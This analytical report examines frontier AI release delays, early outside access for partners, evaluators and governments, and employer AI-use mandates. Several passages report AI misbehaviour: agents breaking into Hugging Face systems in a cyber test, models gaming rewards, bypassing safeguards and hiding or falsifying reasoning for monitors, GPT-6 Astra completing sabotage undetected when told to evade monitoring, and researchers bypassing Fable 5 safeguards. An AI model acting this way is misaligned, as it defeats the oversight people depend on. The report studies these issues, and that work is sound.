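OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, 195 to 225 days later. It began recruiting outside experts to test the model in the same month that training ended, so the period when only staff had access was probably much shorter. Some members of the public also used GPT-4 before its release, through a new Bing chatbot that Microsoft opened to a limited number of users on 7 February. Microsoft did not confirm that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 until 14 March.

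In its GPT-4 launch post, OpenAI wrote that it had been using the model internally, with great impact on support, sales, content moderation and programming. It didn't say how it judged that impact or when any of these teams started, so the post doesn't establish how long they used GPT-4 before release.

OpenAI attributed the wait to six months of work on aligning the model, partly with lessons from ChatGPT, which it had launched in November 2022. According to GPT-4's system card, OpenAI also wanted to avoid speeding up a race between developers. It had asked expert forecasters how to reduce that risk, and they suggested, among other things, delaying the launch by a further six months. The card doesn't date this advice, so it is unclear whether OpenAI took any of it.

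Anthropic waited longer with its first Claude model. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it trained the model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before deploying it publicly. Anthropic did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. A few companies, including Notion and Quora, tested Claude privately for some months before Anthropic opened it to other customers on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. That was roughly nine to twelve months after training.

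This explanation is credible, since Anthropic gave up the chance to launch a chatbot before ChatGPT. However, the company ended the wait because public models had caught up, and didn't cite any test that Claude had newly passed. A developer that follows this rule will keep a model inside for about as long as it is ahead of public models.

### o1 and o3

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December, 84 days later. It has not published the date when its staff first used the model. In July 2024, Reuters reported on an internal document about a reasoning project code-named Strawberry, which its reporters had seen in May. The document shows that the research was under way by May, but not whether staff had a model they could use for work.

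The history of o3 is better documented, though it also lacks a starting date. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 and invited outside safety researchers to apply for access. It released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Safety testing was only part of the reason for the delay. In February, Altman said OpenAI would include o3 in GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He reversed this in April, saying that combining everything was harder than expected and that the company wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand.

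The o3 that OpenAI released to customers in April was also a different version from the one it had shown in December. OpenAI later confirmed this to ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a reasoning test and had tested the December version. The 117 days therefore run from the announcement of one version to the release of another.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

The starting date for Mythos Preview is known exactly, but the length of the wait depends on which release is counted. Staff got the model on 24 February, after the 24-hour alignment review. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners. The first version for general use, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June. Three days later the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline until 1 July, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

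| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First staff access, 24 February | First outside pilot user, date unpublished | Fewer than 42 |
| First staff access, 24 February | Announcement, 7 April | 42 |
| Announcement, 7 April | Release of Fable 5, 9 June | 63 |
| First staff access, 24 February | Release of Fable 5, 9 June | 105 |
| First staff access, 24 February | Return of Fable 5, 1 July | 127 |
| First staff access, 24 February | General release of Mythos Preview itself | No release |

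The usual figure is 42 days, which is a fair measure of how long the public didn't know what Anthropic's staff were using. It slightly overstates the internal-only period because of the pilot users.

The 105-day count is closer to what most people mean by a wait for release, but it spans two models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June launch, describes Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, as updates of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff may have had the updated model for only part of those 105 days.

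The public also got a more limited version than the staff had. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The public's wait for a much better programmer can reasonably be counted as ending on 9 June, but the wait for the hacking ability that made Anthropic hold the model back continued past that date.

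### GPT-6 Astra

The earliest public sign of staff using GPT-6 Astra is from 1 August 2026, when OpenAI posted *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which credits its results to "an internal version of Astra". Staff needed time to obtain the results, check them and write them up, so they almost certainly had the model by July. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 33 days after the post. Staff therefore had the model for at least 33 days before release, and could easily have had it for twice as long.

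On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra reached that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) put the release delay at a few weeks.

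OpenAI also stopped some training that summer, for a partly separate reason. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back one very large run until 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the larger runs on hold were for future versions of Astra, so this longer delay probably affected Astra's successors more than the September release.

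Neither the start nor the end of Astra's internal period has a single clear date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted use before staff more broadly could use Astra models as coding agents, so "first staff use" could mean the start of either stage. On 3 September, only a limited set of organisations got the model, and OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, promised it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The version those users received refuses advanced security work, such as writing code to prove that a flaw can be exploited.

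The table below compares these cases. It also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, which the US government asked the company to release in stages. The date of first outside access is often missing because testers usually get a model without a public announcement.

| Model | Training ended or staff use began | First outside access | General release | Stated reason for the wait | Source |
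|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Trained in spring 2022 | Private testing some months before release | 14 March 2023 | Safety research; not speeding up AI progress | Anthropic |
| GPT-4 | Training ended in August 2022 | Recruitment of testers began in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | Alignment work and testing | OpenAI |
| o1 | Not published | Before 12 September 2024 | Preview 12 September, full version 5 December 2024 | None given | OpenAI |
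| o3 | Not published | By 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | Safety testing, then product plans and capacity | OpenAI |
| Mythos Preview | Staff use from 24 February 2026 | Before 7 April 2026 | None; Fable 5 followed on 9 June | Hacking ability | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not published | By 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | Government request | OpenAI; Quartz |
| GPT-6 Astra | In use by 1 August 2026 | Before 3 September 2026 | In stages from 3 September 2026 | Safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions | OpenAI |

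### Why companies wait

Most of these waits had more than one cause, and companies obviously prefer to mention safety. It helps to ask what had to happen before each release.

A delay for safety testing can end once the results are in. The clearest example is from July 2025, when Altman postponed an OpenAI model that anyone would be able to download and run. According to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025), he postponed it about a week before the planned launch to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. It was the second postponement that summer. OpenAI had good reason to be careful, because a company can't recall a downloaded model the way it can switch off one on its own servers. OpenAI released two downloadable models on 5 August.

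Security work takes longer because someone has to build the protection. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Meanwhile, its partners could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) had proposed using the internal period this way, as an "adaptation buffer" that gives defenders a head start on attackers. Every week of such a wait does some good, whereas extra weeks of testing are useful only if they find something new.

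Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview voluntarily. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to do so, according to the model's system card. OpenAI's policy required stronger safeguards before it could release Astra, so OpenAI had less discretion, at least on paper.

Product work is probably the most common cause of delay and the least documented, because few companies will announce that a model is dull to talk to or breaks their app. o3 is unusual because Altman publicly changed the plan twice and gave product reasons for the second change.

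Computing needs seem to affect how widely a company releases a model more than when it does. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards used over 700,000 hours of computing, measured in hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. That would take only about 70 hours on 10,000 such chips, though fixing what the attacks revealed presumably took much longer. The same post says a faster version of Sol would be available only to select customers until OpenAI had more capacity. With Astra, ongoing safety work also takes more computing. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitored.

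Competition can lengthen or shorten the time a model stays inside. Delaney and Acharya argue that as models become better at research, a company has less reason to sell rivals tools that could help them catch up. They mention an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition and that the company would not release for months. But OpenAI never said it was protecting its lead, and an experimental model can have shortcomings that delay its release. Competition also gives companies a reason to release, because one that withholds its best model loses sales to any rival with something similar. So far, Delaney and Acharya's argument explains why companies might keep models inside better than it explains any particular delay.

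Delays caused by government action are the easiest to date, because their start is public. At the US government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the general release began 13 days later, on 9 July, after the administration approved it. OpenAI cooperated but objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it would keep the best tools from users and defenders.

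The government went further with Fable 5, interrupting internal use as well as public access. Its directive of 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it cut off every customer.

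The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. If Anthropic's tests were sound, keeping the model offline for 19 days did little to improve security. The new filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

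### Should some models never be released?

In November 2026 the question became whether to release some models at all. Mills reported in Axios on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some people inside and outside the companies wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others questioned whether the companies should train new models.

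Developers had held models back before. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi called Mythos Preview the first model other than OpenAI's GPT-2 that its developer at first withheld entirely from the public. That overlooks the first Claude, though Anthropic held it back without announcing it. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, about nine months after announcing the model. The people who spoke to Axios were discussing withholding models more permanently.

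They were worried that models trained by reinforcement learning were getting better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. They were also worried that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. OpenAI's published tests of Astra lend the second worry some support. When told to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected, and its written reasoning was less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to OpenAI. But those tests mostly show what Astra can do when asked, and in other tests it respected security restrictions more reliably than Sol.

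An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Axios quoted, neither company denied that the debate was happening or committed to releasing or withholding any model.

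Anthropic is right that much of the danger remains when a model is used only internally. OpenAI usefully distinguishes between people misusing a model to attack others and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. Withholding a model prevents most misuse by outsiders but does nothing about unauthorised actions inside the company. If Mythos Preview had been badly misaligned, it could have done great damage on the day staff first got it, which is why thezvi called allowing internal use potentially the most important decision.

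Much of what Axios's sources described was difficulty controlling models, which were hard to contain even in internal tests. Restricting models to internal use is an odd remedy for that problem, and the people who want to stop training new models have the more consistent position. Keeping a model internal makes much more sense when it behaves well but would be very useful to criminals.

Some people favour a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal but release products built on them, in fields such as science and mathematics. OpenAI did something like this when it published hundreds of its internal model's proofs. Mathematicians gained the results, but OpenAI chose which problems to try. A company that did this with all its best models would also gain a private advantage in research, even if its safety reasons were sincere. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether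 it was withholding the models for safety or for that advantage.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how widespread a view is at companies with thousands of staff. Still, the proposal would only turn what Anthropic was already doing with Model 2 into a general policy.

### Are the waits getting longer or shorter?

Too few dates are public to show whether major models now stay inside for less time before release. GPT-4 and the first Claude were released between half a year and a year after training, while Astra was released 33 days after the public first learned that staff were using it. Astra's wait appears much shorter, but it is counted from a different starting point. A trend would require several exact dates for first staff use, and Anthropic has published only one, while OpenAI has published none for the models in the table.

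The time from announcement to general release can be calculated from two known dates, but it mostly reflects when companies choose to announce a model. It was 117 days for o3, 63 days from Mythos Preview to Fable 5, and 13 days for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was zero for GPT-4, which OpenAI announced and released on the same day.

The pace of releases is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on 9 July 2026 and began releasing Astra 56 days later. If a company that replaces its flagship every couple of months held each one for eight months, it would be selling models long out of date by its own standards. Delaney and Acharya wrote in 2025 that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. That was true of the first Claude and GPT-4, but they gave no dates for later models. A typical flagship probably waits less time for release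 now than it did in 2022.

That conclusion applies only to released models. Suppose a company's staff start using five models in January. The company releases four of them after 40 days and still has not released the fifth in December. The average wait for its released models will stay at 40 days however long the company holds back the fifth. Waits could therefore be getting shorter for most models and much longer for a few, and the published dates would show only the first change.

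New checks before staff get a model can also distort the count. If a company spends an extra week testing a model before wider internal use but still releases it on the planned day, the measured internal period shrinks by a week, although the public waited just as long. Anthropic's delay to the first stage of training would not appear in the count at all. To measure this properly, outsiders would need to know when training ended and when broad staff use began for every major model, including those a company decides not to release.

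## Which outsiders get unreleased models first?

Developers often give a few chosen outsiders access to a model after staff start using it and before its general release. Some build products with the model or use it for research. Others use it to fix their own software before attackers get similar tools, or look for dangers in the model itself. Governments do a little of each. What a group gets, and what it must promise in return, depends mainly on why the developer wants it to have the model.

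| Purpose | Who chooses | What they get | Head start | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building products | The developer | API access, occasionally with extra features | Weeks to about half a year | Partners keep quiet until launch |
| Scientific research | The developer, from applicants | A research tool built on a model | Months to over a year | Testers can usually publish results |
| Cyber defence | The developer, sometimes with the US government | API or coding agent with fewer safeguards | Months, or permanent | The developer usually stores and monitors requests |
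| Safety evaluation | The developer | API access, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Days to four weeks | Confidentiality agreements |
| Government testing | The developer and the government | Early access for tests | 30 days under a US order | Terms largely unpublished |

In most of these arrangements the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and outsiders only send requests to the model.

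### Product partners

In its launch post for GPT-4, OpenAI named six organisations it had given early access, all of which had already built something with the model: Duolingo, Be My Eyes, Stripe, Morgan Stanley, Khan Academy and the government of Iceland. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, has written that OpenAI contacted him in the summer of 2022. His staff therefore had roughly half a year, under a confidentiality agreement, to build the tutoring assistant they announced on launch day.

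Be My Eyes, whose app helps blind people, was the only partner with access to GPT-4's ability to read images. ChatGPT's paying users had to wait until the autumn for it. Early access let OpenAI show finished products at the launch, and it let the partners announce theirs while competitors were still joining a waiting list for the API.

Microsoft had a stronger position than any of the six, because it was a major investor in OpenAI and ran OpenAI's models in its own data centres. The first users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot were testing GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft described the model only as a next-generation OpenAI model.

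Users soon found that the Bing chatbot could turn hostile in long conversations, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Ten days after opening Bing, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. Partners who were each testing one narrow product in secret would probably not have found these faults, and if they had, the public would not have heard about them.

### Scientists

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. Research organisations could apply to try it, and Google called the ones it chose "trusted testers". A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and several agents running on Gemini 2.0 then propose hypotheses, criticise and compare them, and refine the best ones.

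José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested Google's AI co-scientist before the company announced it. His team had spent years working out how a family of genetic elements spreads between species of bacteria, and had not yet published the answer. He gave the co-scientist the question, and within two days it ranked the team's hypothesis first. Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google told him it did not. New Scientist later pointed out that the system had been given a 2023 paper in which the team reported an important part of the answer.

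This kind of test works only if the scientist has a result that the model can't have read, so the most useful testers are scientists willing to share unpublished work. They need secrecy at least as much as the developer does. The Copenhagen team's later complaint about Anthropic's enzyme discovery shows how easily such an arrangement can lead to suspicion, even when nobody alleges deliberate copying.

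Google similarly gave selected academics early access to AlphaEvolve. University mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano worked with Google staff on the follow-up paper about AlphaEvolve's mathematics. The paper covered 67 problems, and on most of them AlphaEvolve only matched the best known result. This account is fuller than the one Google gave of using AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure.

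Both tools ran on Gemini models that the public could already use in some form. Google was rationing the software around the models and, presumably, the computing power to run it.

### Security defenders

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release, so it created a programme to give defenders access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it, so they probably started within about a month of the company's own staff.

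Members reached the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider. They could use it only for security work, such as searching their own code for flaws or simulating an attack on their systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, or about $2 million each if 50 members shared it equally. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

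Before the announcement, Anthropic had used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

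Anthropic then extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

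In the same post, dated 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. It released Fable 5 a week later. The release can be reconciled with the post because Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were deliberately broad. An Anthropic manager told Axios that they would also divert some legitimate security work to a weaker model (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026), so defenders still had good reason to want the restricted version.

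In October, Anthropic moved from choosing members itself to taking applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they must show evidence such as security certifications or past test reports.
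- **Specialized Access** covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

Unlike in a product partnership, the confidential information here is mostly the customer's. Anthropic normally keeps these customers' requests and the model's answers to check for misuse, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the default period as 30 days. A bank that searches its own software for weaknesses therefore leaves a record of them with Anthropic for a month, unless it has an exemption. Anthropic is developing a way for customers to keep the data on infrastructure they control.

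By contrast, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) proposed using identity checks and objective criteria, which the company planned to automate over time. It rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI had introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, and said in April that it would expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

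The models with wide access, however, were ordinary ones that refused fewer requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber for security work and gave it to a limited group of vetted companies, organisations and researchers. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview, and CyberMaterial reported that about 30 partners could use the updated version in June. A few trusted customers tried GPT-5.6-Cyber before its launch in August. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, went first to selected members of OpenAI's top tier, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

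By then OpenAI had renamed the programme's tiers. Daybreak Blue provides general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual filters on security requests, and Daybreak Red adds the specially trained cyber models. OpenAI tested the models on a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that Sol completed 1.5 percent of these requests for ordinary users and 2 percent for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent.

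Out of 1,000 such requests, a Blue user would get 20 answers and a Red user 950. The gap comes mostly from how often the models refused requests. Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on one test of finding and reporting flaws and on a hard test of developing exploits under the standard limit, so the main benefit to Red members at that point was fewer refusals.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber turned 948 known Linux flaws into working attacks, compared with 166 for Sol in the same setup. But GPT-6 Cyber is based on Astra, a newer model than Sol, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from security training. Its "critical" rating can't show this either, because Astra had already received the same rating.

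### Outside safety evaluators

Developers also give unreleased models to groups that test them for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. These evaluators usually work through an API under a confidentiality agreement. For GPT-5, OpenAI also let METR read the model's reasoning, which makes it easier to tell whether a model is cheating on a test. METR disclosed in its report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, a condition METR had not accepted for its other reports.

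These groups often get little time to test. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Michael Chen (miclchen) collected the published figures, mostly from system cards and evaluators' reports. He compiled the list with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked it. The list also includes Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks.

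| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 6 days |
| o1-mini | METR | 12 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Up to 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
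| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |

OpenAI's system card gives the first figure for o3 and METR's report gives the second. They agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 working days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Only GPT-5 comes close. METR received it exactly four weeks before its release, although the evaluation took three weeks. The British institute had three days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the European figure.

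The list includes only models whose developers published a testing time, so it can't show what is typical. Some of the periods run from first access to launch, while others cover only the days of active testing. But these differences in measurement are too small to explain why almost every period is well under four weeks.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, ran out of time while testing Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no glaring misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

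Apollo concluded that it would need new, time-consuming experiments to learn much more, so it declined to give any formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, ten days after Apollo received the second version.

Apollo was right to decline, since a brief "no problems found" would have sounded more reassuring than it should have. Anthropic also deserves some credit for reporting the refusal in its system card, though the refusal didn't delay the launch.

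### Governments

Governments get early access partly because they, too, evaluate models. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had given GPT-5.4-Cyber to the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so that they could test the model's hacking abilities and safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations. The testers looked at the risks of cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

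In the United States, intelligence agencies then took a larger role. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a June order under which developers can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems. The order does not let the government approve or block a launch. Agencies that got the full 30 days would have slightly longer than the European code's 20 working days, and longer than almost any evaluator in Chen's list.

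The White House finalised the testing framework in early August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The NSA has a leading role. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. Because the framework was unpublished, outsiders couldn't tell how agencies had to protect a model, or whether they could use what they learned for anything besides testing. The second question matters because the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones.

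The government has also had more power than the word "voluntary" suggests. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a few partners at the government's request, and Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the June directive. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations only after the government approved. The government also takes part in reviewing Specialized Access, so it now helps decide which private companies get the least restricted models.

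The US government has also influenced which other governments can test unreleased models. The Trump administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the British institute before release. It had reversed that request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

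### Should developers choose who goes first?

The argument for selective access is strongest when the people chosen maintain widely used software. If Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw found with Mythos Preview, people without access to the model are safer too. Firefox users benefited in the same way from GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity and began to fix soon after receiving the reports. Willison (2026), who often writes critically about such models, thought Anthropic's restriction sounded necessary.

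The value of a head start depends on how fast people can use it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that 99 percent of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unrepaired when it announced the model. Anthropic wrote in June that checking and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. About two months later, OpenAI slowed Astra's release over "critical" hacking abilities, so defenders may have had less time than Anthropic predicted.

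The DeepLearning.AI article also found "elements of a publicity stunt" in the restricted release and compared it with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. The comparison is weak, because OpenAI was worried about disinformation that GPT-2 might produce, while Mythos Preview had already found flaws that the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux accepted and fixed. Anthropic benefited from the attention, but it could still have had a real safety reason for restricting the release.

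The objection about favouritism is harder to answer. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection to others as well as fixing their own code, so a smaller competitor without the model could lose customers to them however good its staff were. OpenAI went further in August by letting companies such as Cisco and IBM build its cyber models into products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

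Anthropic replies that it chose partners whose failure would hurt the most people, and that it planned to widen access as its safeguards improved. It has largely done so. Independent researchers can now apply for a Mythos model, and the price has fallen by about two-thirds, to $8 and $40 per million tokens. But individuals could not apply until six months after Glasswing launched. Glasswing's existing members are also moving into the Specialized tier, though Anthropic tells most operators of critical infrastructure that they don't need it. Unless Anthropic makes these early members qualify again, they will keep access that newcomers have to qualify for.

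OpenAI's promise of objective criteria is probably fairer for its ordinary models. But OpenAI and Anthropic both check applicants' identities for the lower levels of access and reserve their least restricted models for a small group. Some selection is hard to avoid when a model can produce working attacks, but a company doesn't have to choose who gets access on its own. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing.

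Developers also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants early access to the next model has a reason not to offend the company that supplies it, and the company can stop inviting an evaluator it finds troublesome. METR's and Apollo's reports show that evaluators can still publish awkward findings or refuse to give a verdict, but the public sees only the evaluations that took place. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues more broadly in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* that people shouldn't have to accept AI systems entirely on "institutional faith".

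Developers' reasonable wish to protect their secrets justifies confidentiality about trade secrets, but not a right to approve an evaluator's conclusions. Outside testing can run while staff are already using the model, which weakens the objection that a month of it would delay every release. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview for six weeks (30 working days) before its announcement. An evaluator that started on the same day as the staff would have had 50% more time than the European code recommends, without delaying the release. It would have had to repeat some tests on the final version, since Anthropic kept changing the model, but it would have had time to design them.

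## Are employees required to use AI tools?

Several developers pressed their staff to use AI more. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, managers at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon (which trains its own Nova models) began to consider AI use when evaluating employees. In the following months, all three companies told staff not to use AI just to increase their usage, and Microsoft and Meta also limited spending, but none of them made AI optional again.

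The table arranges known examples from the mildest pressure to the strongest.

| Degree of pressure | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Free access | Anthropic gives engineers Claude Code, with no known mandate | Since November 2024 |
| Training and encouragement | OpenAI holds Codex sessions for staff | Spring 2026 |
| Dashboards and leaderboards | A Meta employee ranks the company's 250 heaviest AI users | April 2026 |
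| Usage targets | Amazon wants 80 percent of its developers to code with AI every week | Early 2026 |
| Part of performance reviews | Meta makes "AI-driven impact" a core expectation | 2026 reviews |
| Stated condition of the job | A Xiaomi manager says light users on the team can resign | 2026 |

### How far each company went

In a June 2025 email, Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, told managers that using AI was "no longer optional" and that they should consider it in performance reviews, according to Erin Davis (2025) in *‘No Longer Optional’*, which relays a Business Insider report. HR Grapevine (2025) quotes milder wording from the email, in which Liuson asked for AI use to be part of managers' "holistic reflections" on an employee, and adds that Microsoft was only considering a formal metric. The email is weak evidence of a rule for all Microsoft staff because Liuson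 was writing to the managers of one division.

Google's position is less clear. In June 2025, Megan Kacholia, an engineering vice president, asked software engineers to use AI to improve their coding. A spokesperson denied that the company was considering AI use in performance reviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*. But by early 2026, managers had told non-technical employees that AI use could count in their reviews. Some sales teams had weekly quotas for using tools that record calls and take notes, according to Particle.news' *Big Tech Starts Scoring Staff on AI Use*, a summary of press reports. Google may have changed its policy, or it may have no company-wide rule and leave the decision to each manager.

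In November 2025 Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, told employees that the company would review their "AI-driven impact" from 2026 and reward exceptional results, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reported that the policy was fully in force by February. WIRED reported that in practice Meta looked at how much employees used chatbots and agents in their daily work. Meta also included token use among the hundreds of measures in its performance system, according to 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information.

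Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TelecomLive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*. Managers could follow each employee's use through an internal system called Clarity. The Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* reported in February 2026 that Amazon also considered AI use in personnel evaluations. One request a week was enough for a developer to count toward the target, but developers hoping for promotion had reason to use AI more.

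In February 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a plan with two goals for the end of March, which gu-log's *Inside OpenAI* (2026) explains. The first was for engineers to turn first to an agent, rather than a code editor or terminal, for any technical task. The second was for OpenAI to have evaluated the default way of using agents as safe and productive. No other company's known targets included a safety condition.

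Brockman specified no penalty in his plan, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether it met either goal. The Next Web complained that the company's later paper on Codex use did not address whether OpenAI encourages its staff to use the tool. This is a little unfair because the paper mentions the training sessions, though it doesn't discuss bonuses or reviews.

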